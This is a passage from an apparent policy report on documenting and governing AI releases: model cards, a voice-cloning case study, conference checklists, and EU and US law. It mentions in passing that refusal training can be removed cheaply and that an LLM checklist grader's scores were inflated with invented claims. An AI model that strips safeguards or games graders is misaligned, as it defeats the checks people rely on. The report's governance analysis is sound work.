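The drafts need careful editing too. In a test on popular cards, the tool used the ten most similar cards for each model. It found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved were on their lists. Many of the others were real risks the developers had missed, but some were wrong, such as a warning that a model could create false images when it couldn't create images.

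For the speech group, a draft based on past incidents would probably include telephone fraud but not the clip-cutting script, which other models' cards would not mention because it is specific to this release. A tool like this works best as a check after the group has written its own answers, because a group that starts from a plausible draft may simply sign it.

### What the assessment could reuse

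The table matches each field of the illustrative release form to the datasheet or model card sections that could supply part of the answer.

| Assessment field | Datasheet | Model card | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release and recipients | Distribution | Model details | Code and scripts; who gets each item |
| Uses | Uses | Intended use | Foreseeable misuse |
| Misusers | Nothing | Nothing | Skill, money, time and motive |
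| Route to harm | Nothing | Nothing | Each step from download to harm |
| People harmed | Composition, collection | Factors, ethical considerations | People who neither use the system nor appear in the data |
| Failures without malice | Composition | Results, caveats | What happens to a person when the model fails |
| Safeguards | Preprocessing, if it removed dangerous material | Ethical considerations | How easily a recipient could remove them |
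| Benefits | Motivation | Intended use | How much a narrower release would preserve |
| Remaining risk | Nothing | Ethical considerations, in part | Comparison with existing tools |
| Evidence | Collection | Metrics, evaluation data, results | Tests of misuse |
| Signatures | Motivation | Model details | Independence and disagreement |
| Code | Preprocessing, for cleaning software | Nothing | Whether it runs without the weights; work saved; harmful steps |

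The existing documents are best at describing the release, and most of their gaps concern what other people might do with it. The NIST draft would fill some of these gaps, with fields for known residual risks, incidents and outside evaluation. It has no field for who might misuse the release or how that misuse could lead to harm.

Developers should link to the datasheet and model card instead of copying them into the assessment, because someone will eventually correct a fact in one place and not the other.

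The gap is largest for code because repositories have no widely used equivalent of a model card. Most have a README, an introductory file whose contents depend on the author but usually cover installation, examples and the licence. Some also explain how to report a security flaw, but those instructions don't address the danger of code that works as intended, such as the speech group's script. Readers of a model card may not find the code, since only 59% of the records that Erfan and colleagues generated linked to a code repository.

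A short risk file in the repository's main folder would fix most of this. It would contain the answers to the three code questions, a line about each script that collects data or sends output somewhere, and a link to the full assessment.

### Who keeps the record current?

Whoever publishes a change should update the record, because nobody else is likely to know exactly what changed. The original developer would be responsible for its own new versions. Anyone who uploads a modified model would be responsible for assessing it as a new release.

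The second assessment can be short. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that developers who alter a dataset before training on it link to the original documentation and describe only the differences. The same method would work for models. Someone who compresses a model could link to the original assessment and add two lines, while someone who trains it to stop refusing requests would have to rewrite the answers on safeguards and remaining risk. Many developers copy the original text unchanged, which hides the difference between these two cases.

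Corrections to a dataset are harder to pass on. Suppose one of the speech group's volunteers withdraws consent in June. The data manager deletes the recordings, gives the dataset a new version number and notes the change in the datasheet. But the model trained in March used those recordings, so its card should name the dataset version it was trained on, and the head of the group has to decide whether to retrain it.

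Current standards are fairly weak on maintenance. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites researchers who want standard categories for model versions and attribution. The NIST draft has fields for a maintainer and a list of changes, but both are optional. A publication rule should require a named maintainer and the date of the last check. The record should also show when a group's grant has ended and nobody has taken over.

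Hosting sites could alert developers when the record changes for a model or dataset they have built on. The alerts would reach only developers who had declared what they used, and just 39% of the records in the study by Erfan and colleagues listed any datasets.

### What to make public

The assessment needs a public version and a fuller private one, but outsiders can't check what stays private. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise that the same details can help both honest users and attackers, and they leave developers to judge what to disclose. They expect public documents to be less thorough than those for business partners or regulators.

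There are good reasons to publish as much as possible. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that staff often behave differently when they expect outsiders to see their decisions. Readers also notice gaps, and one developer in the RiskRAG studies felt that a report with little detail was "actually hiding information about its risks".

The public version could be a short summary, and the private one a confidential annex. For the voice-cloning model, the group could divide the material like this:

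| Subject | Public summary | Confidential annex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Fraudsters could imitate relatives on the telephone | Which banks send large transfers without a second check |
| Safeguards | Only clinics receive the model; each copy has a hidden mark | How the mark works and which changes destroy it |
| Evidence | How many listeners each tool fooled, by language | The recordings and settings that fooled the most people |
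| Harmful code | The group withheld one data-collection script | What the script does and how it works |
| Disagreement | The fraud investigator thinks the group understates the risk in English | The investigator's estimates of what gangs earn |

A detail belongs in the annex if it would save a capable misuser time and the public doesn't need it to judge the release or protect themselves. The scam call from a supposed grandchild is already well known, so leaving it out would protect nobody. The list of banks would greatly help fraudsters, and the group should send it to the banks.

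The two smaller languages are a harder case. If the group says publicly that the model adds the most risk in those languages, fraudsters would learn which ones to target, but the people most likely to receive the calls would also be warned. The group should probably publish the warning, because the paper has to list the languages anyway and a fraudster could work out the rest.

At least one person outside the project has to read the annex, or the public must trust the developer about what it contains. The summary should name that reader and record whether they agreed with the decision. The group could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a long number computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. If the model later causes harm, investigators could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed the annex since the hash was published.

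Somebody has to store an annex securely, and suitable readers may be scarce, but most releases wouldn't need one. A student who publishes code for sorting photographs of leaves has nothing sensitive to withhold, and could post the whole assessment beside the code.

The annex should also have a review date. Once the banks have added a second check, the list of banks that lacked one is harmless, and publishing it would let outsiders see how well the group had judged the risk.

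## How would it fit with the rules of conferences, journals and preprint servers?

Several leading AI conferences already require authors to declare what harm their work could do, and some have ethics reviewers who read the declarations that raise concerns. These conferences could therefore add the risk assessment to their existing forms. The main obstacles are that the current questions mostly don't cover code, and that authors can publish everything before a reviewer sees it.

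### What authors have to declare now

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist at the end of every paper and rejects papers without one before review. In the 2026 version, authors answer sixteen questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Most of the questions are about whether others could reproduce the results.

The conference also has a code of ethics, which covers misuse more directly. NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers in its handbook to state whether their approach could facilitate theft, fraud, harassment or the impersonation of public figures, so the code applies to the speech group's voice-cloning model. Models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

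NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors deserve credit for being open about possible harm. Reviewers can flag a paper that may breach the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper and suggest precautions, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and says that the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. The conference can also investigate a paper after publication, revoke its status and inform the authors' employers.

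ICML, another large machine-learning conference, uses an impact statement instead of a checklist. If a paper's effects are the familiar ones of advancing the field, ICML lets authors copy two stock sentences stating that there are many possible consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML's *Research Ethics* also does not require authors to deal comprehensively with speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

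The table adds four venues. ICLR is a machine-learning conference, the ACL conferences are the main ones for language technology, and USENIX Security is a leading computer security conference. *Nature* is a general science journal.

| Venue | What authors declare | Who reads it | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Sixteen-question checklist | Reviewers; ethics reviewers if somebody flags the paper | Advice; rarely, rejection |
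| ICML | Impact statement, sometimes two stock sentences | The same | The same |
| ICLR | Acceptance of a code of ethics; an ethics statement is optional | The same | The same |
| ACL conferences | Checklist that includes the risks of the work; section on limitations | The same | Rejection for misleading answers; acceptance with conditions |
| USENIX Security | Section on ethics; list of shared materials, with reasons for withholding any | Reviewers; research ethics committee | Rejection |
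| *Nature* | Possible hazards, on its life-sciences form; whether readers can get the code | Editors, with outside advice if needed | Changes; refusal to publish |

None of these venues routinely requires a management plan. ACL conferences have come closest, by accepting some papers on condition that the authors first deal with the ethics reviewers' concerns. But these conditions usually apply to the paper's text, whereas a management plan would also cover what the authors do with their models and code.

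### A question that leaves out code

The NeurIPS question closest to the proposed rule is item 11, where authors say whether the paper describes safeguards for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". The examples are language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet, and the question doesn't mention code.

Some authors take the wording literally. Mao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response*, published software that predicts how parts of a radio chip will behave. They answered "N/A" and began their justification with "The released asset is code, not a high-risk model". Their code is almost certainly harmless. But if the speech group published its training code and clip-cutting script while keeping the weights and recordings private, it could truthfully give the same justification, even though the script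 automates the first step of a telephone fraud.

Authors also interpret the answers differently. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) published a set of tests for scientific software. They also saw no high risk of misuse, but answered "no". According to the instructions, "N/A" is the answer for a paper that poses no such risks, so "no" should mean that a risky release has no safeguards. An organiser who searched for "no" answers would find this harmless paper and miss the speech group's script.

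The two papers also responded differently when asked whether they discussed positive and negative effects on society. Wyder and colleagues answered "yes", but explained that they had discussed effects on scientists and not on society as a whole. Mao and colleagues answered "N/A" and said they saw few direct routes to harm. These examples show that the justification can be more informative than the answer, though two papers are too few to show how common such answers are.

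NeurIPS could fix the biggest gap by changing "data or models" to "code, data or models". It could also require anyone who answers "N/A" to name the riskiest item in the release and say why it is safe. Mao and colleagues would have to add one sentence, and the speech group would have to look through its repository.

The guidance under the neighbouring question is already better than the question. It tells authors to consider harm from a system that works as intended, from wrong results, and from misuse. It also lists gated release and monitoring among the precautions they could discuss. These are parts of a risk assessment and a management plan, but authors don't have to commit to any of them.

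### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other members of a computing society's academy for younger researchers proposed that peer reviewers expect papers to cover negative effects as well as benefits. NeurIPS began requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020. That year it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advice from ethics reviewers, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The conference replaced the statement with the checklist in 2021.

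Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements from 2020 and sorted the contents by theme. They recorded whether each consequence was good or bad, how specific it was, how certain the writers sounded, and which area it affected, such as privacy, jobs or the environment. They also recorded what the writers thought somebody should do about it.

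In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers accepted that year. They compared authors by country, employer and subject to see how far each group engaged with the task and how willing it was to discuss harm. They concluded that a venue needs to give authors a reason to take the task seriously, tell them clearly what it expects, and discuss the results openly.

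Both studies are about text, so they can show that a statement is vague, but not whether writing it changed what the authors released. The four rejections don't settle this either, because nobody knows what those authors would have written or published without the requirement.

Critics expected from the start that the statements would become a formality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), based partly on two public workshops, supported compulsory statements but warned that they could become another "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. The institute wanted researchers to consider a project's effects before starting it, when they could still change it. The worry persists because researchers can submit ICML's stock sentences whether or not they have thought about their work.

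One reply is that even a formality can make some people think. A stronger one is that most papers are harmless, so a stock answer saves time that would otherwise be wasted. But this holds only if somebody can tell when a stock answer is wrong. A short set of factual questions would help, because it is harder to copy an answer about whether a repository contains a script that collects voices than one about "societal consequences".

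There is some evidence that authors improve their checklist answers when they get criticism. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model, offered to authors for the 2024 conference, that compared each checklist answer with the paper. Authors submitted 234 papers to it. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found the assistant useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make. Authors who submitted a paper twice tended to write longer justifications the second time.

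The participants were volunteers, and most of the checklist concerns reproducibility, so the trial is only weak evidence about assessments of harm. Of the 52 authors who reported problems with the assistant, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict. More seriously, Goldberg and colleagues could raise the scores it gave by having an AI rewrite the justifications with invented claims. Such an assistant could help honest authors find gaps before they submit, but a conference shouldn't use it to judge whether authors are telling the truth.

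### Holding back the grant at Stanford

Stanford University tried a stronger incentive. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who win a grant from a participating programme get the money only after they complete a review of the risks to society. In *Ethics and society review* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped to create the process, evaluated its first year.

The researchers write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. For each risk, they commit to a way of reducing it. A panel of faculty members from several disciplines reads the statement and asks for changes where it sees gaps. The funder releases the grant once the panel is satisfied.

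In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, whether the researchers had involved a wide enough range of people, dual use, and who the data represented. All the researchers who answered the survey were willing to submit future projects to the process, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Other grant programmes at Stanford later adopted the process.

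These results are encouraging, but the survey was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of researchers whose projects changed runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were judging their own projects, and they may have been reluctant to criticize a process that controlled their funding. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review.

Even so, the design answers much of the criticism of impact statements. The review comes early, a person replies, and the researchers have something to lose. A conference can offer the reply and the stakes but not the early review, because the project is over by the time the paper arrives. It also has to handle far more papers than the 41 proposals Stanford handled in a year.

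The two could work together. If the speech group had gone through such a review, it could have sent the conference its original statement with a page on what had changed since. The reviewers could see whether the group had kept its promises, which they can't learn from a statement written just before the deadline.

### What researchers said they would accept

Researchers may be more open to review than the complaints about checklists suggest. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey.

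The survey described prepublication review as a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing work that might do harm. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise it, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. People who knew more about AI safety, or gave it a higher priority, were more likely to agree.

In the survey, 84% of respondents also thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought so about the trained model. Support for compulsory sharing was also lower for code and training data than for methods and results, although respondents wanted to encourage sharing all of these. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and industry on this.

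A rule that lets authors publish a paper while holding back the weights therefore fits what most of these researchers believed. But the 59% endorsed discussions inside their own institutions, and some might object to a conference that made acceptance depend on the outcome. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and they were more likely to be academics and tended to have less-cited work than those who didn't.

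The survey is also seven years old, from a time when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages and nobody could download a highly capable chatbot. Opinions may since have moved towards caution because the models are more dangerous, or towards openness because so many people now depend on downloaded weights. More recent surveys of language researchers, by Kaffee and colleagues and by van Miltenburg, were much smaller and focused on dual use, so they can't show which happened.

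### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The most complete proposal for the research community comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In a 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, it made two recommendations to each of three groups.

| Group | Recommendation | What the proposed rule could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
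| Researchers | Disclose more about the work and its risks | The standard questions |
| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss later consequences | Published examples of good assessments |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project | A first draft before data collection |
| Research leaders | Praise people who identify possible harm | Credit for an assessor who finds a serious problem |
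| Conferences and journals | Include consequences in the criteria for peer review | A question about whether the assessment is credible |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review for risk | Outside readers for releases that trigger a plan |

The last recommendation is the most important for a management plan. A reviewer chosen for expertise in speech synthesis can judge whether the cloned voices sound natural, but may not know how banks handle large transfers. The Partnership notes that researchers are rarely trained in risk assessment. It suggests a shared pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities, who would sign confidentiality agreements.

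The Partnership also recognised that review could cause problems. Researchers may avoid review if it is slow, so low-risk work needs a quicker process. Small organisations could find it harder to comply than large ones, and whoever runs the review could gain too much power over what others publish.

It also raised the possibility that authors could submit a discussion of risks as a condition of acceptance without publishing it. This would suit the confidential annex, but conferences would need a separate channel for it. NeurIPS publishes the checklist as part of each accepted paper, along with the ordinary reviews, but authors decide whether to make the ethics reviews public.

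### When venues want the code

Some venue rules push authors towards publishing more. ICML considers whether code is easily available when deciding which papers to accept. If two papers are equally good and one group withholds its training code because of the risk of fraud, that group could lose its place to the other. The Partnership on AI describes a worse case, in which a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference that requires all data to be public rejects the paper.

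NeurIPS is more flexible. Under its checklist instructions, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. Authors must still offer a reasonable way to check the results. For a closed model, this could mean giving access only to registered users.

Venues already accept commercial reasons for withholding material. Mao and colleagues couldn't publish their dataset because of commercial licences, but they answered "yes" to the question about open access to data and code and explained how others could recreate the data. A conference that accepts a licence as a reason to withhold data should also accept a documented risk of fraud.

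Developers could use "risk" as a convenient excuse to withhold code. In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the working code that the journal's policy normally calls for. The model predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Many scientists protested in an open letter. The journal defended the exception partly on biosecurity grounds, but the company also had a commercial interest in drug discovery, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. In November the company released the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics who applied.

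USENIX Security expects authors to share their materials by default and justify any exception, which is a good basis for a compromise. Under the proposed rule, authors who withhold something would point to the part of the assessment that explains the danger, and say how a reviewer can check the results and when they will reconsider the decision. The Partnership lists several options for the timing. Authors could announce a fixed release date, wait for an event such as a defence becoming available, or promise only to review the decision on a certain day.

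If the conference accepts the reasons for withholding the code, reviewers should treat the paper as if the code were available. Otherwise they would still be penalizing authors for caution. If the conference rejects the reasons as a pretext, the authors can publish the code or submit elsewhere.

### When the work is already public

The greatest weakness of conference review is that it often comes too late. AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a version of the paper not yet peer reviewed, on a server such as arXiv, and they may publish the code and weights the same day. NeurIPS and ICML both allow preprints. For ICML 2026, authors had to submit by 28 January and the conference began on 6 July. Weights published with a submission would have been online for more than five months by then.

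The rule needs to delay only the weights, code or data that could do serious harm. The speech group could post its paper in January and keep the model private until somebody had read its plan. Banning preprints would also solve the problem, but researchers would lose far too much. Preprints let them establish who had an idea first, get comments and share results quickly, and most pose little danger.

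Conferences could encourage this by requiring an assessment dated before the first public release of any of these files. When submitting its paper, the speech group would confirm that it finished the assessment before anyone outside the group could download the model. If it had published the weights first, the program chairs could refuse the paper. Refusing the paper wouldn't undo the release, but the next group would know about the possibility of refusal when choosing a release date.

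Conferences should also let authors replace or withhold a dangerous file before publication. ICML encourages authors to submit code for reviewers to inspect. If it accepts the paper, it publishes the original submission and the supplementary files. Authors can change the final paper, but ICML gives them no way to attach new supplementary files to it. If the speech group had left the clip-cutting script in the folder it sent to reviewers, acceptance would put the script online, even if an ethics reviewer had asked the group to remove it.

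Preprint servers could act earlier. When authors upload a paper, the server could briefly ask whether they are also releasing code, data or weights, and provide a space to link to the assessment. Expecting the server's staff to judge the answer would be unreasonable. Moderators at arXiv check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, which is much less work than estimating how a model might help criminals.

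*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is an early test of automatic screening in biology. It searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints for worrying terms and found 2,361 matches. A language model then rated the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232. If the rest were similar, the model would flag about 550 of the matches, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. A small team could read that many over two years.

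The flags weren't reliable enough to act on without a human reader. The model's repeated ratings of the same papers were not consistent enough for firm conclusions on any of the 17 criteria, and Sharma and colleagues had no large set of expert judgements to compare them with. AI releases would be harder to screen this way. The abstract of the speech group's paper would mention voice cloning, but the script would appear only in the repository.

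Authors would also leave a strict preprint server for less strict ones, or post papers on their own websites. Sharma and colleagues note that biologists can already avoid journal review by using a preprint server. A firm requirement would therefore work better on the sites that host weights and code than on preprint servers.

### Where the form and the plan could enter

A conference could use the assessment at several points. This table lists example steps, and a venue could adopt some without the others.

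| Point | What happens | Main benefit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any release | Authors complete and date the assessment | They can still withhold everything | The conference sees it only later |
| Submission | Authors attach the assessment, and a plan if they meet the trigger | Reaches every author | Many will copy an old answer |
| Review | An outside specialist reads each plan and its annex | Finds mistakes the authors missed | Suitable readers are scarce |
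| Acceptance | Chairs accept the paper on condition that the authors improve a weak plan | Authors have a strong reason to comply | Some files may already be public |
| Code release | Somebody compares the public repository with the plan | Finds scripts that should have gone | Organisers have usually moved on |

A conference has the most influence over authors when it accepts their paper, because they badly want to publish and have little work left. Acceptance is also a good time to check that they have done what they promised. For example, the speech group's plan includes having an outsider search the repository for the clip-cutting script. The conference could ask for that person's short report before publishing the final paper, and the chairs would need only a few minutes to read it.

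The check at code release is the easiest to neglect because a group may publish its repository months after the conference, when the reviewers have gone and the organisers are preparing for the next year. Authors could name a date in the plan and send the conference a link to the finished repository. If no link arrives, the conference could send every author an automatic reminder.

### Who would read them?

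In the earlier illustration, screening 20,000 submissions led to 1,150 management plans. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each. At five plans each, the conference would need 230 people to read every plan once, or 460 if two people read each. In 2026 the reviewers would have had two weeks for the main round, from 6 to 20 July, and the first week overlapped with ICML.

A conference may not be able to find enough specialists in fraud, biology, computer security and privacy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests making requirements stricter as the risk rises, which would also help if specialists are scarce. One person could review most plans, spending an hour on each, and the conference could assign a second reader only where a mistake might kill someone. It could also start with one subject, such as synthetic voices and faces, to learn how long the reviews take.

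ICML's method for sharing ordinary reviewing could also help with reviewing plans. Submitters must normally name a qualified author of each paper to review for the conference, and anyone with four or more submissions must review. Similarly, a group whose release requires a plan could supply one person to read another group's plan. That person would at least have just done an assessment. But researchers who know the same technique may overlook the same risks, so a plan about fraud still needs a reader who knows about fraud.

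Conferences can enforce declarations at scale when they have a way to check them. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, for breaking its rule on AI-generated writing. It would request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. The organisers used detection software and ran several analyses to look for false positives before deciding.

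Software can't detect that a team has understated how useful its model would be to a thief. Organisers could instead choose 100 assessments at random each year and ask a specialist to spend two hours on each, checking the files as well as the answers. That would take 200 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to spend an hour on every plan. It would also cover assessments from authors who said they didn't need a plan, which nobody else at the conference would check for mistakes.

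## What do laws already require, and who could enforce more?

Laws can bind companies that never submit papers and so aren't subject to conference rules. By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess serious risks and document how they manage them. New York was due to follow on 1 January 2027. These requirements don't apply to small specialised models, and hardly any law deals with code published on its own. Hosting sites, funders and universities could cover some of what the laws leave out.

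### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation includes test results, but none of this amounts to an assessment of misuse.

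A developer who releases the model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write either set of documents, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on these rules which licences qualify for the exemption. A developer can keep the exemption if it checks who its users are or forbids particular uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, but loses it if it limits the model to research. A developer that limits its model to research could therefore have to do more paperwork than one that doesn't, even if the limit makes misuse less likely.

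Under the guidelines, the developer who uploads a model to a public repository is responsible for it, not the site that hosts it. A free upload can count as placing the model on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, so it is debatable whether a university that gives its model away has placed it on the market.

The Commission's guidelines are weak on modified copies of models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing a model's refusal training can cost tens of dollars, so the person who uploads the unsafe copy will almost never reach that threshold. The Commission could still act, because it treats the amount of computing only as an indicator of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities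 or systemic risk.

### Models with systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are close enough to those of the most advanced models that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

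Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from any of these requirements.

The detail is in a voluntary code. A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) promises to write a Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way. The report includes:

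- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and with what safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders had a say
- test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation
- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do
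- the safeguards and their limitations

This is the closest the law comes to the proposed assessment and plan. The illustrative release form would be better with the entry on when the reasoning stops holding. For example, the speech group's case for an English-only version of its voice-cloning model depends on equally good free tools remaining available, and the group should write that down.

The code's timing suits hosted models better than open weights. The company has to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Nobody has to approve the release in either case. If the report raises concerns, the regulator can still restrict a hosted model,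 but three weeks is enough time for people to copy downloadable weights. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model, but a recall does little once other people have downloaded the weights.

Outsiders see less, because signatories publish a summary only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

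### Enforcement so far

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit therefore applies only to companies with turnover above €500 million a year.

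The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to supervise a few dozen large models, but not to read assessments from everyone who publishes a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

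In an open letter in November, several non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They have a good case, because a developer that understated its computing could avoid every systemic-risk duty unless the Commission found out some other way.

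### When research stops being exempt

The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also mostly doesn't apply while researchers are still building and testing a system, but a system covered by the Act must comply once it goes on the market.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption for purely scientific models as narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act applies in many more cases than AI researchers realise. For example, the speech group could train its model in the laboratory under the exemption, but research is no longer the model's sole purpose once eight clinics use it to give patients a voice.

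### Two European rules that reach small systems

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not consented. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Developers may not market a system made for either purpose. The ban also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification, unless the developer has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The ban has no computing threshold. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned ones.

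The ban's wording includes audio, so it could apply to a public release of the speech group's model. A program that reads any text aloud in anyone's voice can produce a sexual recording of a real person, and the group's watermark would not stop it. The group listed harassment on its form but missed this. Its plan to let clinics create a voice only with the patient present is a much stronger safeguard than the watermark.

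How regulators will treat open releases is uncertain. The ban applies to complete systems, and someone who downloads weights and code must first assemble them into one. The European Union also says in the amendment's preamble that a developer's response to reported misuse should be reasonable for its method of release, and gives open-source releases as an example.

The Act also requires providers of systems that generate speech, including open-source ones, to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can detect. The group's watermark might satisfy this rule even though it is easy to delete.

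Neither rule requires developers to write an assessment before release. But a small group that has never thought about misuse is unlikely to discover that the rules apply to it, so an assessment would help it comply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

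The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to ZwillGen (2025), they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it every year and report risk assessments to the state. They must also publish a summary of their assessment by the time they release a new model of this size. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU, so public embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

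*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A thousand separate telephone frauds would not count, however much the victims lost in total.

Another California law applies to much smaller developers. The summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes an existing duty to post documentation about training data, in effect a partial datasheet, before making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians. The summary mentions no minimum size, so the duty could cover the speech group's model if the group released it publicly.

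New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents about risk management and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. As in California, the largest developers face the most requirements. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, gives the threshold for that group as $500 million. It calls the final law narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

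The most useful difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the Act (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It could specify a standard form without a new law.

A company shouldn't need a different document for each government. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. It is written for an imaginary company and has no legal force, but it shows how much the two regimes have in common.

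### The US government

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order describes state laws as "discordant", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. The threat of a challenge may still discourage other states from passing stricter laws.

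The federal government's procedure for reviewing models before release is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 provided for a review of up to 30 days, and the framework that followed in August reportedly covers only closed models. If so, it excludes open-weight models. A month of testing would be more valuable for these models, because developers can't recall the weights or restrict who gets them after release.

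### China

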